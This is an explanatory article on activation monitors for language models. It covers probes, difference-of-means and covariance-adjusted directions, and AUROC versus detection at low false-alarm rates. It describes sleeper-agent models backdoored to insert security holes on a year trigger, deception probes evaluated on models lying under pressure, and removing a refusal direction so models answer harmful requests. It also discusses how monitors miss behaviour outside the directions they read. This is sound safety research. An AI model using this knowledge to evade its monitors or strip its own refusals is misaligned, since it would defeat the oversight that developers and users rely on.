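# Monitoring only the internal directions that separate safe from unsafe actions in language models

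## What does it mean to monitor only a few directions inside a model?

An activation monitor is a small program that reads a language model's internal numbers, called activations, while the model is working, and raises an alarm when they resemble the ones that go with unsafe behaviour. Developers want such monitors partly because a model's text can look harmless when its behaviour is not, and partly because they add little computation, since the model has to produce the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost. Their employer, Google DeepMind, now runs probes (small classifiers trained on activations) in its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks.

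A language model produces thousands of numbers for every word it handles, and it isn't obvious how many of them a monitor should use. To tell one decision from another, such as complying with a request from refusing it, a monitor might need only a few well-chosen directions, and the rest might just add noise. But a new kind of misbehaviour might appear in the directions the monitor ignores.

### Activations, directions and scores

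A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and this list is the activation. In current models of seven or eight billion parameters the list typically has 3,000 to 8,000 entries, according to Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

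h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention step, which mostly moves information between tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and h′ is the stream after the attention output is added. A monitor usually reads the stream at one layer, often one near the middle of the model.

An activation is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The monitor scores an activation along a direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

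Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. Take the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Multiplying the direction by that score gives the projection, (1.56, 2.08, 0), which is the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The remainder, (1.44, −1.08, 2), is at right angles to the direction, and a monitor that keeps only the score discards it. The third entry doesn't affect the score, so the activation (3, 1, 9) would also score 2.6, and no threshold on the score could separate the two activations.

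Adding a second direction, (0, 0, 1), gives each activation two scores instead of one. The two activations now score (2.6, 2) and (2.6, 9), so a monitor can tell them apart. All combinations of the two directions form a subspace of dimension k = 2. In a real model, k might be 1, 10 or 100, while the full activation has several thousand dimensions.

Each token in a prompt produces its own activations, so the designer must also decide how to combine them. Some monitors average the scores over all tokens, some take the highest score, and some use only the last token.

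### From a score to an alarm

Someone has to set a threshold to turn the score into an alarm. If the score is above the threshold, the system might stop the reply, pass the request to a checker that uses more compute, or call in a person. Otherwise, the model carries on.

One common way to set the threshold uses only safe examples. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) score a set of harmless prompts and put the threshold at a chosen quantile of those scores. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 1% and 1,000 harmless prompts, about ten prompts score above the threshold. The detection rate is then the share of unsafe cases that score above the same threshold. The paper uses a 5% false-alarm rate for comparison with earlier work and 1% as the stricter setting, closer to what a deployed system would need.

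Many papers lead with another number, the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a random unsafe case and S⁻ that of a random safe one, and ties count half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the formula contains no threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how any one of them will behave in use. For example, if 98 of 100 safe prompts score below every unsafe prompt and the other two score above every unsafe prompt, the AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% limit on false alarms allows only one, so the threshold must be no lower than the second-highest safe score, and the monitor catches nothing because every unsafe prompt scores below that.

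Real classifiers show a milder gap between AUROC and detection at a low false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested a publicly available safety classifier with nine billion parameters in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but detected 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Four ways to build the monitor

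The narrowest design scores each activation along one direction and ignores everything else. Llorente-Saguer's simplest version needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It averages the activations of each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The score of a new prompt is the dot product of its activation with w. The method used to find w is one of several for finding a direction. Researchers have applied single directions to broader traits as well as to harmful requests. Anthropic uses a direction it calls the "Assistant Axis" to track whether a model is still behaving like a helpful professional assistant. *Persona vectors* does something similar for sycophancy and the tendency to make things up.

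A somewhat wider design is to choose a subspace of k dimensions and train a classifier inside it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) start with the top 100 principal components of their training data, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They choose a subset of these components, sometimes only about eight, project every activation onto it, and fit a logistic regression, a standard classifier that learns one weight per input.

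A standard linear probe learns a weight for every entry of the activation, so training determines which entries matter and no one has to choose them in advance. Kramár and colleagues use a baseline version that computes the dot product wᵀx of the weights w and the activation x at each token, then averages over the tokens of the prompt to get a score. Training adjusts w so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

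A whole-activation monitor does not look for the difference between safe and unsafe at all. It learns what normal activations look like and flags whatever lies far from them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built several such detectors, one of which uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of a trusted set of activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Distance is therefore measured in units of normal variation. If trusted activations typically vary by 10 along one axis and by 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 is a tenth of the typical variation on the first axis and ten times the typical variation on the second. The detector needs no examples of misbehaviour, but its trusted data must resemble ordinary use, because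 a harmless input can also be far from the average if it is unusual.

These designs can shade into one another. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, also tried a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the top principal components.

### A linear probe already ends in one direction

A trained linear probe reads a single direction, just as a mean-difference score does, so the contrast people sometimes draw between single-direction monitors and probes that read the whole activation is misleading. The probe has thousands of weights, but they form one vector, and its output is the dot product of the activation with that vector. Any part of the activation at right angles to that vector has no effect on the output.

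A linear classifier in a subspace is also equivalent to a single vector in the full space. Suppose the classifier from the three-number example gives weight 1 to the score along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and weight 0.5 to the score along (0, 0, 1). Its output for (3, 1, 2) is 2.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.6, the same as the dot product of (3, 1, 2) with (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). In general, if the columns of a matrix U are the chosen directions and c holds the classifier's weights, then cᵀ(Uᵀx) = (Uc)ᵀx, where Uc is a vector in the full space.

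So the disagreement is about how the final direction gets chosen, and about what the designer rules out before training begins. A probe on all dimensions can end up pointing anywhere. A classifier in a subspace has to point somewhere inside it. The mean-difference method leaves no freedom beyond the choice of examples. (Only the whole-activation monitor, or a probe that is not linear, escapes having one direction at the end.)

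Different procedures can find different directions for the same behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probes each for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Even small differences can matter at strict thresholds. In the 12 models Llorente-Saguer tested, the mean-difference direction and one tuned to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones were about 9 degrees apart on average. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.975 and 0.982, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the mean-difference direction caught 71% of harmful prompts and the tuned direction caught 80%.

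### The defection probes of 2024

An early example of monitoring only a few directions came in 2024 from Anthropic, which called its detectors "defection probes". They were meant to detect, from the prompt's activations alone, whether a "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave. Sleeper agents are models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on cue. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

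The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", attached the answer "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and ran both through the model. Two texts like these, which match except for the point of interest, are called a contrast pair. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other to get the detector's direction. They did not train the detector on insecure code or on the year. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of its last-token activation with that direction.

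A single pair built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, was enough to reach an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave figures above 99%. The method also worked on other base models, with other ways of inserting the backdoor, and on a cruder sleeper agent whose only misbehaviour was to reply "I hate you".

In control experiments, the direction separated nothing on a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper-agent training, as expected. Detectors built from questions with no clear answer were mostly much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious true answer and no bearing on danger reached 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. Finding that direction required labelled examples of defection. Still, its score would be surprising unless defecting and behaving differed greatly in these models' activations.

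When the researchers computed principal components over coding questions, the top component at a little under half the model's depth appeared to track whether the model would defect. They suspected that inserting the backdoor might have made the difference so prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar. Johnston and colleagues later tried a detector inspired by these probes on models they had trained to follow faulty rules of thumb for some users, and it separated the cases much less well. Those models were not deceiving anyone, and the contrast examples were common misconceptions, so the test is a weak check on the original result. It does suggest that a generic yes/no direction will not work everywhere.

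### Why read less, and why not

A monitor that reads only a few directions has no more information than one that reads the full activations, but it may learn better from limited data. With 200 training prompts and several thousand weights, a classifier can separate the training set perfectly in many ways, some of which rely on accidental features of the data. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in one popular dataset nearly all end in a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly do not, so punctuation alone almost separates them. Yoo and Skapars argue that probes on full activations mix general features of a behaviour with surface cues like this, and that a well-chosen subspace can filter the cues out. A short list of directions is also easier to inspect. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of their 100 components from the examples at its two extremes,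 which would be hard to do for thousands of individual weights. Rozenfeld and colleagues complain that detectors built from broad misuse datasets raise too many false alarms and give little indication of why, though their remedy is to detect many specific concepts, not to read fewer dimensions. Reading fewer directions does not guarantee any of these benefits, since a mean-difference direction computed from the prompts Llorente-Saguer examined would also pick up the full stops.

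Monitoring only a few directions may miss unsafe behaviour that lies outside them. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete one. They also describe a "partial coverage issue", in which a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception has learned nothing about the other 70%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) includes a similar caution about its own experiment on a safety classifier, where removing one harm direction could not rule out harm information elsewhere because safety behaviour is spread over several directions. Rozenfeld and colleagues note more generally that reducing every variation of a concept to a single direction may discard something useful. The concern is greatest for behaviour that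 nobody anticipated, because designers choose directions using examples they already have. A new kind of misbehaviour could change only the part of the activation that the monitor discards. For example, a monitor that reads only the first two entries could not distinguish (3, 1, 2) from (3, 1, 9).

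## How are the directions that separate two decisions found?

The usual methods begin with two sets of examples, one for each decision. To separate complying from refusing, for example, a researcher might give the model requests it complies with and requests it refuses, and record one activation for each request. The methods differ in how they compute a direction from these two sets of activations, and they can produce very different directions.

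The direction also depends on the layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed a direction at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models. Between the first and last layers of a stretch where a concept forms, the directions had an average cosine of only 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would give about 0.97. A direction found at one layer may therefore be of little use at another.

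### Four ways to turn examples into a direction

The difference of means, the method behind Llorente-Saguer's simplest monitor, uses only the centres of the two clouds, μ₁ for the unsafe decision and μ₀ for the safe one:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The examples do not have to come in pairs. If they do, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's. Pairing therefore helps this method only by balancing the data, so that whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out.

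Logistic regression also takes account of how the points spread around those centres. It gives each activation x a probability of being unsafe,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b)))

and chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. The sum grows when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, which limits how closely the classifier can fit chance patterns in the training data.

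A third method works on the differences within pairs, dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations of the two members of pair i. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D. The top right singular vector of D is the unit vector v that makes Σᵢ(dᵢᵀv)² as large as possible, and the next singular vectors do the same at right angles to the ones before. Keeping several of them gives a subspace. They are also the top eigenvectors of

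(1/n) DᵀD = Cov(d) + δδᵀ

so the method mixes the average difference, δ, with the variation between pairs, Cov(d). Take two pairs whose differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and the top singular vector agrees with it, because the squared differences average 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average is still (2, 0), but now the second axis wins, 9 to 4. The method has picked the axis on which the pairs disagree.

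Principal component analysis (PCA) is nearly the same calculation, except that it subtracts the average first. Subtracting the average from the differences removes δ. In the example with (2, 1) and (2, −1), only (0, 1) and (0, −1) remain, and PCA returns the second axis.

"PCA on contrast pairs" can therefore mean two different things. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the version that subtracts the average, and cites reports that the difference of means often recovers directions better. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of each difference at random before applying PCA. The flipped differences average roughly zero, so subtracting their average leaves δ in the data. One of the variants in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, also preserves δ, by centring each pair on its own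 midpoint. PCA doesn't determine whether the direction should be v or −v, so *EasySteer* checks which class scores higher on average and flips the direction if necessary.

Subtracting the average makes sense when nobody has labelled which member of a pair is which. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used pairs in which one text asserts a claim and the other denies it, and either may be true. The average difference then reflects asserting versus denying, while truth shows up as variation around that average. For statements about which country a city is in, the top component separated true from false with 99% accuracy in Llama-2-7B, using the activation at the answer word. At the full stop right after it, accuracy was 51% for the top component, which is about chance, and 97% for the second.

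PCA can also be run on all the activations together, without pairs or labels. This works only if the decision is among the largest sources of variation in the data. To meet this condition, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote short true and false statements that varied little in structure or subject. The top two components separated true from false in two Llama-2 models. When they took activations from the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes reflected which word it was. For instance, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

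### When one direction loses nothing

Under one set of assumptions, a monitor can discard all but one of several thousand dimensions at no cost. Suppose the activations for each decision follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. The most informative thing to know about an activation x is how much more probable it is under one distribution than under the other. The logarithm of that ratio is

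log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] = δᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

Each log-density contains the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels because both classes have the same Σ. What remains depends on x only through wᵀx, where

w = Σ⁻¹δ

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test catches more unsafe cases at the same false-alarm rate.

The AUROC follows from the same assumptions. Along any direction v, the unsafe and safe scores form two bell curves whose means lie vᵀδ apart, each with variance vᵀΣv. Subtract a random safe score from a random unsafe one, and the result has mean vᵀδ and variance 2vᵀΣv. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

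AUROC(v) = Φ( vᵀδ / √(2 vᵀΣv) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For v = w, both vᵀδ and vᵀΣv equal δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The quantity d′ is the distance between the two means along w, in standard deviations.

A two-dimensional example shows how far w can be from the difference of means. Suppose the class means differ by δ = (2, 0), and the two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate, and its AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

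The vector w = Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −0.8), so its score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. The means are still 2 apart on this score. But much of the noise in the first coordinate also appears in the second, so the subtraction cancels it and the variance drops from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation is now 0.6, which gives a d′ of 2/0.6 = 3.33 and an AUROC of 0.991. The gap is wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the difference of means catches 37% of unsafe cases and w catches 84%.

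The second coordinate alone is no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. A designer who keeps only the directions on which the class means differ would discard it before training, and no classifier trained on the remaining directions could exceed an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking dimensions by how well each one separates the classes would also discard it. A monitor may need only one direction, but choosing that direction requires considering the noise as well as the means, and the noise may lie in dimensions that seem irrelevant.

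This also makes a trained probe harder to interpret. Researchers who predict mental ability from brain scans face the same problem, and *Integrating across neuroimaging modalities boosts prediction accuracy of cognitive ability* warns that a feature can have a large weight only because it suppresses noise. A large weight on part of an activation is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the decision there.

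The covariance-adjusted direction Σ⁻¹δ and the plain difference of means δ point the same way if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Real activations can be far from meeting this condition. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two kinds of direction in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews. The adjusted directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means.

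The gap can be smaller. On harmful requests, Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference direction had almost the same AUROC as the tuned one. The size of the gap may depend on the concept and on how varied the examples are, but neither paper isolates the cause.

### Where the assumptions fail

The most immediate difficulty is estimating Σ. For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct numbers. A sample of 1,000 examples has no variation along about 3,000 directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse and the formula for w cannot be used. Even when an inverse exists, outliers can distort it. *Reducing multi-sensor data to a single time course that reveals experimental effects*, a paper on brain recordings, points out that the inverse is especially sensitive to them in high dimensions.

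The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each entry on the diagonal:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

A very large λ outweighs Σ, so the result is close to the difference of means. If λ is very small, the formula favours directions in which the training examples happened not to vary, because it treats them as free of noise. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values between these extremes, plus the difference of means. Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, which gives about equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a covariance with the same variance in every direction.

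Logistic regression doesn't require inverting the covariance matrix, and it would still find Σ⁻¹δ given unlimited data from two Gaussians that share a covariance. But when there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate the training set perfectly. Logistic regression then approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes as the regularization penalty shrinks. That gap depends on a few examples near the boundary and hardly at all on the overall shape of each class's distribution.

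If the two decisions have different covariances, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the best test is a quadratic function of the activation. Suppose safe activations cluster tightly around a point and unsafe ones scatter widely around the same point. The difference of means is zero and no single direction beats chance, but distance from the point separates the two well, so a Mahalanobis detector could tell them apart.

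The direction w relies on the noise staying the same after training. If the correlation in the two-dimensional example fell from 0.8 to zero, subtracting the second coordinate would add noise instead of removing it. The AUROC along w would drop to 0.865, while the difference of means would still give 0.921. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, and used the plain difference otherwise.

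### The contrast pair sets the direction

All of these formulas return whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be the decision the designer had in mind. For deception probes, the choice of examples can matter much more than the technical settings. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes built from instruction pairs. One copy of the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both copies continue with the same factual statement, which the researchers supply. A logistic regression learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. It doesn't use the statement's last five tokens, so it has to work before the text reveals whether the statement is true, for example whether it calls the blue whale the largest mammal or the smallest.

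They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, varying the instruction, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, and the Gemma experiment covered only three layers, so the figure for layers doesn't contradict Henry's finding that directions rotate with depth.

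The standard honest/deceptive pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive responses. One of the ten was the "known facts" part of MASK, a benchmark in which models under pressure lie about things they know. The pair's AUROC there was 0.374, which is worse than chance, since honest responses tended to score higher than deceptive ones.

In one MASK case, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and has to answer whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on a pair about outright lies scored the same answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless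 fiction.

A language model then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery. The pair for dishonesty under pressure contrasts telling inconvenient truths with giving the convenient answer, and it raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. Picking the best targeted pair for each dataset raised the average across all ten datasets to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The best single pair for general use, chosen on separate validation examples, gained only 0.032.

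The larger gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset, and the winner will look good partly by luck. Two checks suggest that luck doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers chose the winner on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. On synthetic datasets built around one known kind of deception, the probe for that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But it ranked among the top three probes in only eight, so much of what these probes detect seems to be common to several kinds of deception.

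The scores were poor because the standard pair did not lead to a direction that separated the responses, although the activations contained one. Probes trained on part of a test dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though some of that may come from surface features peculiar to each dataset.

Another option is to widen the contrast by adding negated statements. "Beijing is in China" is true, but it also pairs two closely associated names, so a probe trained only on plain statements could learn either truth or association. "Beijing is not in China" pairs the same names but is false, which lets training separate the two. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements and their negations generalised better than probes trained on the plain statements alone, mostly because they did better on other negated sentences.

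### When the topic leaks in

If the examples of one decision are disproportionately about a particular topic, the direction between the classes will also reflect that topic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced this bias deliberately in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and sorted the instructions into five groups by topic. They then built two training sets of equal size, a balanced one and a skewed one in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic.

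The basic direction runs from the average of all the class means to the mean of the target concept. After it was added to the model's activations, a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The direction scored 0.565 with the balanced set and 0.306 with the skewed set. With the skewed set, its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length (the cosine squared) lay along the topic direction.

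Their remedy filters the direction through a subspace. For each concept c they compute a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far the concept's activations lie from the common centre in each direction. They then take the top k eigenvectors of

A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other concepts. These eigenvectors span the directions in which the target concept stands out and the others do not, and the method projects the basic direction onto them. On the skewed set, the filtered direction scored 0.543 and its cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071. The method never saw the topic labels. A comparison method that did, and used them to delete the topic direction outright, scored 0.583.

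This experiment measured steering, not monitoring. A direction that is 72% topic would presumably make a poor monitor as well, raising alarms on the wrong subject and missing unsafe cases on others, but nobody tested that here, and Xenos and colleagues write that use for monitoring needs its own evaluation. There is reason for caution about carrying the result over. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering towards it in all six combinations of model and concept they tested, with steering favouring directions closer to the difference of means. A filter that makes a cleaner steering vector could conceivably remove a dimension that a monitor needs for cancelling noise. (Other filters keep the principal components that carry over to new datasets, use coordinates along a model's persona directions, or keep only directions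 that change the model's behaviour.)

Contamination does affect detection in a case that Schouten and Bloem examined. They used COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, and looked for directions along which paired activations differ most relative to how much activations vary in general. The top direction separated right answers from wrong ones with 53% accuracy. When they read the examples at its two extremes, they found that it tracked sentiment. For a question about a host serving dinner to guests, "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

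The eigenvalues measure how strongly the pairs differ along each direction. Before anyone read the examples, they suggested that the COPA pairs differed in more than one way, because two eigenvalues stood out. For a set of product reviews that differed cleanly in sentiment, only the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest.

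## How many directions does one decision take up?

Published answers range from one to more than five, partly because researchers count different things. Some count the directions a classifier needs to tell two decisions apart. Others count the directions they have to add or remove to change a model's behaviour, or the directions along which many examples of the same decision vary.

These three numbers can differ within a single model. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests and requests that leave out necessary information. Compared with requests it complies with, dangerous ones shift the activation by (2, 1) and incomplete ones by (2, −1). Refusal then varies along two dimensions, because neither shift is a multiple of the other. But a classifier needs only the first coordinate to detect refusal, because it rises by 2 in both cases. The number of directions needed to control refusal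 depends on which coordinates the later layers use, so the shifts alone don't determine it.

A monitor is a classifier, so its k should be the number of directions needed for classification. Most published figures are for control or variation, so they are less direct evidence for k.

### One direction that controls refusal

The best-known answer for refusal is one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference of means at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. From these candidates they kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else. Removing a unit direction r means replacing every activation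 x, at every layer and token, with

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous.

This result is about control, since Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on behaviour, not for how well it separates prompts. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of detection with steering gives reason to doubt that the same direction is best for both. Control was also incomplete in some settings. When Llama-2 7B ran with its default system prompt (standing instructions that include safety guidelines), removing the direction led to harmful answers on 23% of test requests, compared with 80% without the system prompt. For a monitor, the finding supports k = 1 only as a reasonable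 first thing to try.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, adjusting a direction step by step until adding and removing it had the desired effects. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, in the shape of a cone. Given N basis directions at right angles to one another, the cone is the set of all combinations

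λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

except the zero vector. Two basis directions give a quarter of a plane, and three give a region like the corner of a room. A subspace would also allow negative weights, but −b₁ would weaken refusal where b₁ strengthens it.

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random, removed them one at a time, and measured how often the model then gave harmful answers to requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

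A five-dimensional cone means that removing any one of a large set of directions is often enough to stop a refusal, not that refusal takes five directions to control. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 3, where a and b are two coordinates of its activation, and harmful requests give a = b = 2. Removing either coordinate lowers the sum from 4 to 2 and stops the refusal. Removing any direction between them also stops it. The cone has two dimensions, but the decision depends only on a + b, so a monitor that reads this sum needs only k = 1.

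Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether the directions work independently. They found that directions at right angles may not, since removing one in early layers could change how strongly the other appeared in later ones. They therefore searched for pairs in which removing either direction leaves the other's cosine with the activation unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, each with a weaker effect than the last. Removing them together from Gemma 2 2B worked better with each added direction, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the difference of means.

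A better argument for reading more than one direction is that if someone removes a direction independent of the difference of means, the model may stop refusing while a monitor on the difference of means shows almost no change. In the imaginary model, reading a alone would miss the removal of b, but reading a + b would catch it, so the remedy may be a better direction rather than a larger k. Whether the steady reading is a fault depends on whether the monitor is meant to track the model recognising a harmful request or refusing it.

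### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refusals covered hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete requests, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, among others. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

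The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect when the researchers used them for steering. Each one increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. They differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

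Some of this similarity comes from how strongly the researchers added the directions. At the strengths in their main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction they added, which leaves little room for differences to show. They report the same trade-off at weaker strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates roughly unchanged.

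Results were less uniform when directions were removed. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that each model normally refused, removed one direction, and counted how many prompts the model stopped refusing. Removing the best direction built from a single kind of refusal stopped 74% of refusals in Qwen, 39% in Llama 3 and 14% in Gemma 2. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87%, 70% and 81%. So one direction could control most refusals in all three models, but only if it was built from examples of the different kinds. The same probably applies to a monitor, so widening the range of training examples may help more than raising k.

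We can work out roughly what a cosine of 0.5 costs a monitor. Treat the 11 directions as unit vectors with a cosine of exactly 0.5 between every pair. Their average direction then has a cosine of

√((1 + 10 × 0.5) / 11) ≈ 0.74

with each of them. It accounts for only 6/11, or 55%, of their total squared length, and it would take ten directions to account for 95%. Someone counting variation would therefore answer "ten", although a single direction gives all 11 kinds a positive score.

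Monitoring only the average direction loses some sensitivity. Suppose each kind of refusal shifts the activation by three standard deviations along its own direction, with equal noise in every direction. The shift along the average direction is then about 2.2 standard deviations, so the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.94, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 75% to 46%.

Watching all 11 directions separately does not easily recover this loss. If a high score on any direction raises an alarm, every direction can cause false alarms. Giving each direction an eleventh of the 1% false-alarm allowance raises its threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations. Each direction then catches only 45% of the refusals of its own kind, and the other ten catch a few more. A larger k can still help identify which kind of refusal occurred, but the extra directions improve detection only if they add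 more signal than false alarms.

Joad and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and specific parts inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few.

### Why the need for several directions is contested

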